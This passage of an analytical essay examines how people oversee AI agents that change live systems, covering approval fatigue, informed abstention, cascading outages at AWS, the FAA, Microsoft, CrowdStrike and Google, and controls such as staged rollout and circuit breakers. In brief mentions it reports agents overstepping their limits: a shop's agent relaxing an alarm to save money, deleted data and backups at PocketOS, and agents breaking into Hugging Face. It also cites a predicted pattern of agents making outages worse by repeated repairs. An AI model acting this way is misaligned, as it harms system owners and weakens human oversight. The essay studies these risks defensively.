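Agents that act on live systems give people actions to review as well as code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the code an agent produces, so a person who reads only the code can miss them. Many coding agents therefore ask for permission before they run a command, and the user may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day.

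Psychologists had reasons to distrust human supervision of automated systems long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation weakens the skills and attention people need when it fails, according to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's summary in *Designing for Doubt* (2026). Later research on automation bias found that people assigned to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example from live supervision. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal last trip, despite repeated warnings.

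Recent figures for Claude Code suggest that permission requests have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

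Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an engineer whose own database was at stake would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful too. The drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by habit or tiredness.

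Users also often have too little information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may keep approving requests because they are tired or need to get on with their work, not because they trust the agent more. It proposes that each request show whether the user could recover from the action.

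People reject an agent's requests much more often when they can judge what it is asking. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been about taste, not danger. Still, reviewing a plan works better than reviewing individual requests when the risk lies in a combination of changes. The shop's engineer would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem in a plan that listed the smaller database, the extra retries and the slower alarm together.

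Experienced users tend to stop approving individual steps. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. These users are supervising the agent as it works instead of reviewing its actions beforehand. That may be sensible for code they can restore, but it won't protect them from a deletion that takes nine seconds.

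### Whether review helps when reviewers miss most errors

Srivastava and Sah offer a formula that helps to separate the issues. They write the expected loss from a decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it occurs. Better models reduce P(F). Review and supervision reduce P(H | F, A), because they can stop a faulty decision before it takes effect.

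The paper calls this a Bayesian decomposition and shows that it follows from basic probability if harm comes only from failures and automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. It also treats severity as independent of automation, which is doubtful for an AI manager, since Knight Capital's loss depended on how many minutes its software kept trading. The paper's numbers for that case are also illustrative. It infers a 98% probability of failure from a single failure and assumes that better oversight would have cut the chance of harm to 15%. The resulting 83% saving shows how the formula works but doesn't measure the value of oversight.

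The formula matches the rough calculation in the first section, where a reviewer caught a share *c* of the harmful changes. Review lowers the middle term from 1 to 1 − *c*. With the same invented figures of one harmful change in 10,000 and a $5 million loss, the expected loss without review is $500 per change.

| Share of harmful changes the reviewer catches | Saving per change | Expected loss that remains |
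|---|---|---|
| 30% (the earlier invented figure) | $150 | $350 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | $68 | $432 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $25 | $475 |

If ten minutes of an engineer's time cost $17, even the worst reviewer in this table, who misses most errors, would be worth paying for, as long as the delay causes little loss. But most of the expected loss would remain, so a company could not rely on such a reviewer to remove the risk.

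Weak review can make matters worse if it makes people less careful. An engineer may test a change less thoroughly when a colleague will review it. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful changes lets through 86.4%, so an increase of only about 16% in harmful changes would cancel the benefit of review. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI agents.

An agent can finish some changes before a person can notice, understand and act, as the PocketOS deletion shows, though the vending business shows that this isn't true of all changes. People can't supervise such fast changes live. They can still review them beforehand, but only if they are attentive, and the evidence suggests that people become less attentive as requests mount up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with its experiment if the reviewer gets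 a few important questions rather than hundreds of trivial ones.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can ask fewer questions by pausing only when something is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this informed abstention and propose three triggers for it.

- **Missing information.** A manager tells the agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much.
- **An unconfirmed state.** The agent can't tell whether its previous action worked. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if the check doesn't settle the matter.
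- **Missing authority.** The next step would make a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The company decides in advance which actions count as high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to judge this itself.

Seven models attempted 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and server management. In 120 hazardous tasks, something necessary was missing, and in the other 24, the safe tasks, the user had supplied it. When a separate program checked each action before the agent could carry it out, the agents held back in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous tasks and completed 75% to 92% of the safe ones. Instructions in the prompt gave far less predictable results. GPT-4o became more cautious, but it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given and completed only 4% of the safe tasks, down from 79% without instructions.

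These results are encouraging, but the test was small. It had only 24 safe tasks, so each task changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. Several of the models tested are also now well behind the best available.

Needless pauses could also bring back the review queue. If the check stopped between 8% and 25% of safe changes, an AI manager making 10,000 changes, one of them harmful, would ask about 800 to 2,500 unnecessary questions. A reviewer who answers six an hour would need roughly 140 to 420 hours, and would probably be approving changes by reflex long before the harmful one came up. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the safe tasks in the test closely resembled the hazardous ones, but it would have to be far lower to avoid this problem.

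The shop's agent might not have paused. It had identified which settings to change and could confirm that each change had worked, so only a lack of authority could have stopped it, and only if somebody had listed those settings as high-impact. The shop would also have needed a rule requiring the agent to present all three changes together.

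## How one wrong change spreads across systems

If nobody catches a harmful change beforehand, the damage depends on how the surrounding systems respond. A cascade occurs when one fault causes further faults in systems that were working. In a common cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a setting or a model, even if none of them causes another to fail.

The online shop can illustrate four mechanisms. The simplest is dependency. If the database stops, login and payment stop too. Another is a shared cause, such as a wrong value in the shared retry setting, which would change how all the shop's programs behave at the same moment. A further mechanism is overload from retries, which kept the shop offline after the network had recovered.

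The fourth mechanism is automated repair that makes the fault worse. Suppose the shop also had a program that restarts any server that answers too slowly. During an overload, every server is slow. Each restart takes a server offline for a minute and shifts its work to the others. They then slow down further, so the program restarts them as well.

All four mechanisms are older than AI agents. Conventional automation caused one of the two large outages described next, and a human technician set off the other, with no AI agent involved in either.

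### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 PM the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. An AWS program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans, so the addresses stay current even if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, two Enactors interfered with each other.

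1. One Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest one everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just come into force.

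This removed every IP address for DynamoDB's domain name in the region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand.

A person reviewing either plan would probably have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault lay in the timing. Human approval can go out of date in the same way. If an agent applies a plan an hour after somebody approved it, and other agents have changed the systems in the meantime, the approval was based on conditions that no longer hold. Prior review therefore needs a second, automatic check when the agent applies the plan, to stop it if anything relevant has changed since the approval.

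Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM. But the outage lasted almost 12 more hours, about four-fifths of its total length, because the failure had spread.

The DynamoDB outage spread first to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 tracks its physical machines through leases, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

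When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew the expired leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As with the shop's overloaded database, fixing the original fault didn't end the overload. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

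The backlog then set off automated repairs that removed working capacity. New servers started before their network settings had reached them, so they didn't respond properly to automatic health checks. The checks took healthy equipment out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks and slowed them down, which triggered an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. At 9:36 AM the engineers turned the failover off, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

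Some of the dependencies were surprising. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries with a common type of account because a defect made Redshift look up those accounts in Northern Virginia. A company that calculated an agent's reach from a diagram of intended dependencies would have missed this dependency.

### The FAA ground stop of November 2026

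On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours, though planes already in the air landed safely, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio connections had become unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the ground stop.

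The trouble started while a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the network, was installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk reported that, according to the FAA, the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. The network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked both El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had been replaced about three weeks earlier.

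Air traffic controllers reported intermittent signals that at times affected both primary and backup lines, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. A backup line helps if the primary line breaks, but not if the same flood of messages reaches both.

The parties disagree about the cause. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee on 1 December that the technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When the technician came back on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through" and that this set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.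 Bedford also acknowledged a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and has asked the manufacturer, Juniper, for a software change. Juniper says its device worked as the installer had configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the router was sound and that the contractor had configured it wrongly, creating a "loop of data" (ABC News, 2026, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*).

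All the parties have a reputation or a contract to protect, and Bedford's account is preliminary. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. But everyone agrees that work at one site led to a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The disagreement matters more for prevention. A rule against forcing an installation that has already failed once might have been enough if Bedford is right, but if L3Harris is right, a reviewer would have needed to know how two types of router behave together.

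The case also shows that a good record can be weak evidence that a rare, widespread failure won't happen. L3Harris had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. If one such installation in 10,000 caused a nationwide flood (an invented figure), the chance of completing 3,000 installations without one would be 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. An AI manager that had made 3,000 successful changes could therefore still carry the same risk.

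### How far a cascade goes

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why some faults die out and others don't. Suppose each faulty change triggers *m* further faulty changes on average. The first fault leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first fault, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*).

The total is 2 if *m* is 0.5 and 10 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A real cascade would still end, because it would run out of systems to break or people would stop it.

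The total is very sensitive to *m* near the threshold. Raising *m* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20, and few companies could measure *m* that precisely. Small faults in the past are also a poor guide to how far the next one will spread. If the number of further faults follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for rare, independent events) with an average of 0.9, about 41% of faulty changes will trigger no further faults.

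Retries follow the same formula. If each attempt fails with probability *f* and a program keeps trying until it succeeds, it makes 1 / (1 − *f*) attempts on average. Traffic doubles when half of all attempts fail and grows tenfold when 90% fail, and the extra traffic makes failure more likely still. With a limit of three retries, the average at 90% failure drops from 10 attempts to 3.4.

Speed determines how much of the sum accumulates before anyone intervenes. The table uses the shop engineer's eight minutes from the previous section and two assumptions: faults spread in rounds, and the engineer's action stops them completely.

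| Further faults per fault (*m*) | Expected total after 8 minutes, one round every 4 minutes | Expected total after 8 minutes, one round a minute | Eventual total if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | No finite limit |
| 2 | 7 | 511 | No finite limit |

If *m* is 0.5, speed makes little difference because the cascade is nearly over by the time the engineer acts. If *m* is 2, the faster cascade does 73 times as much damage in the same eight minutes. Fast agents are therefore most dangerous in systems that are prone to cascades, and a company can reduce the danger by lowering *m* or by slowing the agents down.

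The model treats *m* as constant, but it rarely is. In the AWS outage, the queue of expired leases made further failures more likely until engineers cut the load. A cascade can therefore begin below the threshold and cross it later.

### When many systems share a cause

Suppose a company runs 100 systems and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is 100 × 1% = 1, whether or not the failures share a cause. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all 100 systems is 0.01^100, which is practically zero. If a single shared cause accounts for every failure, the systems fail together or not at all, and the chance of losing all 100 is 1%.

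A shared cause also makes days without failures more common. The company gets through a whole day without a failure only about 37% of the time if its systems fail independently, but 99% of the time if all failures share one cause. Someone who compared the two arrangements by counting trouble-free days would therefore choose the one in which every system can fail at once.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) extend this reasoning to AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views, and they describe the paper as preliminary. They consider a fleet of agents that all run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which banks also use and which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. Their common-shock result is that, because the agents share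 a model, the fleet's expected shortfall cannot fall below a certain level, however large the fleet grows.

A simplified version shows why. Let *S* be the harm per agent from faults in the shared model, and let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the harm from each agent's own faults. In a fleet of *n* agents, the average harm per agent is

*S* + (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*.

If the agents' own faults are equally variable and independent of each other and of *S*, the variance of this average is

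Var(*S*) + Var(*X*) / *n*.

As the fleet grows, the agents' separate mistakes average out, so the second term shrinks towards zero. The first term doesn't change, because every new agent has the same fault.

The next table applies this to agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. In the middle row, a shared fault disables the whole fleet on 0.5% of days, and independent faults account for the rest of each agent's 1% chance.

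| Cause of failures | Average share of 100 agents that fail on the worst 1% of days | Same for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Half shared | 52% | 50% |
| Wholly shared | 100% | 100% |

The simplified version relies on two assumptions, that a shared fault harms every agent at once and that adding agents doesn't make the fault less likely. The first is more doubtful. Agents on the same model have different instructions, tools and tasks, and a model can respond differently to the same request, so many of its mistakes will not coincide. Simultaneous harm is more realistic if the provider releases a faulty update, which Nagaraj and Lee treat as a common shock, or if an attacker finds a text that misleads the model wherever it runs. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave estimating the real ones to later work. The result is a good reason to expect a floor,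 but it isn't enough to tell whether the floor is high enough to worry about.

Dividing a fleet of agents into groups that cannot pass faults to each other helps contain cascades. It doesn't reduce the risk from a fault that all the groups share, because that fault doesn't need to spread between them. Running agents on different models could reduce this risk, but those agents may still fail together if they defer to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents rely more on their peers under stress, failures become correlated across the fleet even without a shared shock.

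Using several models can also lead to more failures. Suppose the best model fails on 0.1% of days and the alternatives on 1%. A company with 100 agents should expect 0.1 failures a day if they all use the best model, and close to one a day if they use a mixture. But if the best model's failures always affect every agent at once, the company also accepts a 0.1% daily chance of losing all 100. It should still choose the best model unless a total failure would be much worse than 100 separate ones, as it probably would be for a hospital or a payment network. Mixing different systems can also create new faults. If L3Harris is right, the ground stop happened because two different types of router did not work together.

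### Agents as first responders

Cascades often spread faster than an engineer woken by an alarm can respond, which is a good argument for letting AI agents respond first. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, makes the argument in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. On-call engineers take turns being available to respond to alarms, including at night. Tane argues that agents can now do most of this work. They would sort the alarms, investigate, fix what they can, and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already gathered. He also argues that as companies build software faster, they create more of this work, until their engineers are too busy with alarms to release anything.

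Companies already use part of this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how its model Claude reads alerts about failures in the company's software pipeline and uses written criteria to decide whether to wake an engineer or wait until morning. Anthropic is satisfied with the results, as would be expected of a company describing its own product. But sorting alerts is much less risky than repairing systems, because an agent can do it without permission to change anything, and its worst mistake would be failing to wake an engineer for a real emergency.

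Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will repair many outages but worries about the complicated ones they can't handle. Tane expects the agents to call a person at that point. Hochstein fears that they will instead try a repair, make the fault worse, and try again. The people who eventually join in would then have to understand both the original problem, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done to the system since. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes.

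Hochstein gives two reasons to take this seriously. The first, from the study of control systems, is that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, but a complex controller is harder for people to understand when it fails. He thinks unexpected behaviour by such controllers contributes to the worst failures of complex systems, and he cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The second is OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. People can usually predict roughly how a colleague will go about a task, but he doubts that they can do this with agents, or that better models will make it easier.

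Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but the AWS outage included a milder version of it. The failover was an automated repair that removed working equipment, and engineers had to turn the failover off before they could restore that equipment. They could work out what it was doing because it followed fixed rules, but an agent that tries a different repair each time would be harder to understand.

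Both men could be right, because they are counting different things. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year, each lasting two hours if an engineer handles it (all figures invented). An agent repairs 90 of them in ten minutes each, which saves 165 hours. In nine others, it tries for ten minutes before calling an engineer, which adds 1.5 hours in total. In the last one, its repairs turn a two-hour outage into a 24-hour one, which adds 22 hours. Overall, the company has 141.5 fewer hours of outages, as Tane would expect.

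The result reverses if an hour of the bad outage costs much more than an hour of an ordinary one. If ordinary outages cost $1,000 an hour, the agent saves about $164,000 on them. If the bad outage stops the whole business and costs $50,000 an hour, the extra 22 hours cost $1.1 million.

An agent's success rate on simulated outages therefore can't settle the dispute. Two agents could each repair 90% of the outages, but one might leave the remaining 10% as it found them while the other makes them worse. A useful test would also measure the state of the system after each failed repair, and how often the agent stopped in time to call someone. Tane's proposal depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them, and the small tests of informed abstention don't show that they can do so in a large outage.

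A company could let an agent add servers or restart a single program on its own, but require a person's approval before the agent deletes data or redirects traffic for a whole region. Even so, repairs that are harmless individually can do harm together. In the AWS outage, each health check removed only a small amount of equipment, but the removals added up.

### What agents have actually done

The third premise in the argument for prior review is that an agent's errors spread from one system to the next or affect several systems at once. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures among deployed agents, and the outages at AWS and the FAA are not further evidence of them.

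A wrong change spreads through dependencies and overload in much the same way whether an agent, a script or an engineer made it. Evidence from ordinary outages therefore applies directly to an agent that can change the same systems.

Incidents with agents are also some evidence of several systems failing together. Lovable's agent put the same kind of flaw into more than 170 applications, which is close to a common cause failure, though the applications did not all break at once. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the data they were supposed to protect.

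There is much less evidence about errors that spread because agents act on each other's work. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) describe how an error by one agent could mislead the agents that depend on it, and how an agent's poor choice could aggravate weaknesses in the underlying software and hardware. They also warn that agents can produce a harmful result together even when each behaves as intended. Their chapter is conceptual and includes no count of incidents. They recommend checkpoints where one part of a system tests what it receives from another before relying on it.

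The AWS outage shows why such checkpoints need to test the content of an answer. AWS had designed its customer support site to keep working without an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. An agent that misunderstands a problem will usually still produce an answer, often a plausible one, so a safeguard that checks only whether a system responds would miss the error.

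Not every error spreads. The Kiro outage stayed within one service in one region. An error spreads if other systems depend on the one the agent changed or share the faulty part. A company can often find these links before it gives the agent permission to make changes, but, as Redshift customers around the world learned, it can't count on finding them all.

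## Staged rollout, rate limits and stop controls

A company can let agents act in small steps and have software measure the effect of each step before the next one, instead of asking a person to approve each change. This is the strongest alternative to prior review, because detecting a fault is easier than foreseeing it and because people get tired when they review 50 requests.

### One change, step by step

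Suppose the online shop's agent wants to install a new version of the product search program, which runs on 100 servers.

1. The agent installs the new version on one server. This begins a staged rollout, which applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if measurements stay normal. Engineers call the first part the canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas.
2. The agent waits while monitoring compares the canary with the unchanged servers. If the numbers stay normal, the agent continues to ten servers, waits again, and then updates the rest.
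3. Meanwhile, a rate limit caps how many changes the agent can start in an hour. Without it, the agent could start hundreds of other changes during the wait.
4. If more than 2% of the canary's searches fail, a circuit breaker stops the rollout and sends customers to the unchanged servers. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured limit is passed.

A rate limit also limits the damage. If a fault takes 43 minutes to show up and the agent may start six changes an hour, it can start about four more before anyone knows. At 1,000 changes an hour, it could start more than 700. Automated repairs need such limits too. After its outage in October 2025, AWS said it would restrict how much equipment a failover could remove when health checks fail.

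The agent must not be able to change any of these controls. The shop's agent relaxed an alarm to save money, and it could have relaxed a circuit breaker for the same reason.

### How long a fault takes to show

The canary's error rate will differ a little from that of the other servers by chance, so monitoring needs enough requests to tell a fault from bad luck. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and the change doubles this to 0.2%. The shop wants to catch such a doubling 90% of the time and to stop no more than 5% of harmless changes by mistake. It compares two groups of equal size, one changed and one unchanged, and looks only for an increase. The number of requests it needs in each group is approximately

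*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates without and with the change. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 1.282 from the 90% chance of detection.

The shop needs about 25,700 requests per group, which takes 43 minutes at 10 requests a second per group. By then, it should expect about 26 failures in the unchanged group and 51 in the changed one.

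| Error rate without the change | Error rate with it | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,150 | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 25,700 | 43 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 85,500 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 257,000 | 7.1 hours |

Serious faults show up quickly, after few extra failed requests. The shop discovers the doubled error rate after about 26 of them. A large company with 1,000 requests a second in each group would need only 26 seconds to detect the same change. The formula applies when the shop checks the result once, at the end. If monitoring checks every minute and stops the rollout at the first suspicious difference, it will stop more than 5% of harmless changes unless it uses a stricter threshold.

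Waiting for measurements can also create a queue. An AI manager that made 10,000 changes one at a time and waited 43 minutes for each would need about ten months. A person who reviewed six an hour would finish in about 1,700 working hours. The advantage of measurement is that software can watch many rollouts at once, provided they affect separate services. If the rollouts overlap, it is hard to tell which change caused a fault.

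The two methods work well together. With a 5% false alarm rate, monitoring would wrongly stop about 500 of the 10,000 changes. A person could review the stopped changes in about 83 hours, and a harmful change that doubled the error rate would probably be among them.

### Faults that pass every stage

The calculation assumes that the fault raises the error rate during the waiting period, but many faults don't. If a change breaks the job that pays suppliers every Sunday, an hour of normal measurements on Monday won't show the fault. A change can also corrupt data slowly. If the payment system starts to charge the wrong tax on some orders, every request still succeeds and the error rate stays at 0.1%. The shop would have to check the amounts charged, as well as the failures, to notice the problem.

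Other faults appear only once the change has reached the whole system. Suppose the agent has already moved the shop's database to the smaller machine and then raises the retry limit for only 1% of requests. If the network fails at the busiest hour, the database gets at most 485 attempts a second, just within its capacity, and recovers. The lasting overload occurs only if the agent raises the limit for all requests, so the canary stage would be safe but wouldn't reveal the fault. Even the full rollout would look fine on a quiet afternoon without a network fault.

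The shop can't try the database move on a small scale first, because it has only one database. The same is true of many changes to shared settings and permission rules.

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 came from a fault that had passed every stage of a rollout. The fault was in a fix for the company's networking gateway servers, which stand in front of services such as Outlook. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, says that the fix "went through safe deployment" over several weeks from July. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Under heavy load, however, the fault made tasks queue for a shared resource. It is worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used weaker machines with fewer cores.

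The load changed about 15 hours before the outage, when Teams moved its traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Such moves are routine. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason. At the busiest time of day in the United States, servers stopped responding, and the traffic system sent their users to the remaining servers, which then failed as well. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, a figure that El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of the final incident report, applies to North America. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* attributes their failure to a separate problem, which Lamanna did not describe.

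The defect's age also slowed the repair. Microsoft has tools for quickly reversing recent changes, including feature flags, which are switches that turn a function off without a new release. None could quickly reverse a change from July. Engineers had to write a new update, and each server needed a restart both before and after the update. As servers came back, waiting traffic immediately overloaded them.

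A longer waiting period would hardly have helped, since three months had already passed. A canary release tests a change only under the conditions that occur while someone is watching. Microsoft could have tested the fix on newer machines under heavier load and limited how far any failure could spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) reports that the company now plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity, neither of which depends on finding the next defect in time.

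### Updates that went everywhere at once

Companies that release their code in stages often don't do the same with the data and settings that control it. The security company CrowdStrike made this mistake at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when it released an update to help its software on customers' Windows computers recognise new attack techniques. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, and the crashes seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines.

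The fault was small. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update told the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Earlier tests had allowed any value in the 21st place, so the software never had to read it. The automatic checker assumed that all 21 values existed. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which increased the company's confidence.

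CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the faulty update counted as configuration data, which did not go through the same stages. The company designed such updates to go out fast so that it could keep up with attackers.

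If the update had gone to 1% of those devices first, it would have crashed at most about 85,000 of them, and probably far fewer, because crashes are easy to detect within minutes. CrowdStrike now requires updates to pass a canary test and then go out to successively wider groups, with a waiting period after each one. Withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they restarted, so they could not simply download a correction.

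Google's incident report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 describes a similar gap. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control, the program that checks whether customers' requests are within their permissions and quotas. Google released the code region by region, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout, so the staged release did not test it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed in every region.

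Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They used a switch they had ready to turn off the faulty part, and had done so everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident started. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to Google's report, a feature flag on the new code would have exposed the fault in testing.

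An AI manager will often change settings, permissions and data instead of writing new programs. Its changes may therefore be the kind that these two companies did not roll out in stages. A company that relies on staged rollout instead of prior review needs to apply it as strictly to a one-line change in a settings table as to a new version of a program.

### Stopping a system that is already doing harm

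Monitoring can detect a fault even when no one can stop it. Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost control of its trading in August 2012, had many signs that something was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new trading code over several days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, which on the eighth server activated a function the firm had abandoned years before. That function kept sending orders because it no longer detected when they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The SEC puts the loss at over $460 million, slightly above the $440 million in Srivastava and Sah's account.

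Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. One of their repairs was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still had the switch turned on, and without the new code, those servers started to run the abandoned function too. Going back to the previous version is a sensible reflex, and a reviewer in a hurry would probably have approved it. If the staff had tried it on one server first, they would probably have noticed the mistake before repeating it on the others. Stopping trading before looking for the cause would have been better still.

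Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading, as a circuit breaker would have, because the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The account's positions reached billions of dollars.

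The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have such automatic limits. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, has a price or size that looks like an error, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

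The rule doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed of modern trading, so it is a good precedent for letting agents act within enforced limits. But a trading firm can add up its exposure in dollars, whatever it trades, while a smaller database, a higher retry limit and a slower alarm have no such common unit. A company can cap the number of records an agent deletes or servers it changes, but these caps would not have stopped the shop's three modest changes.

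### A pause of five seconds

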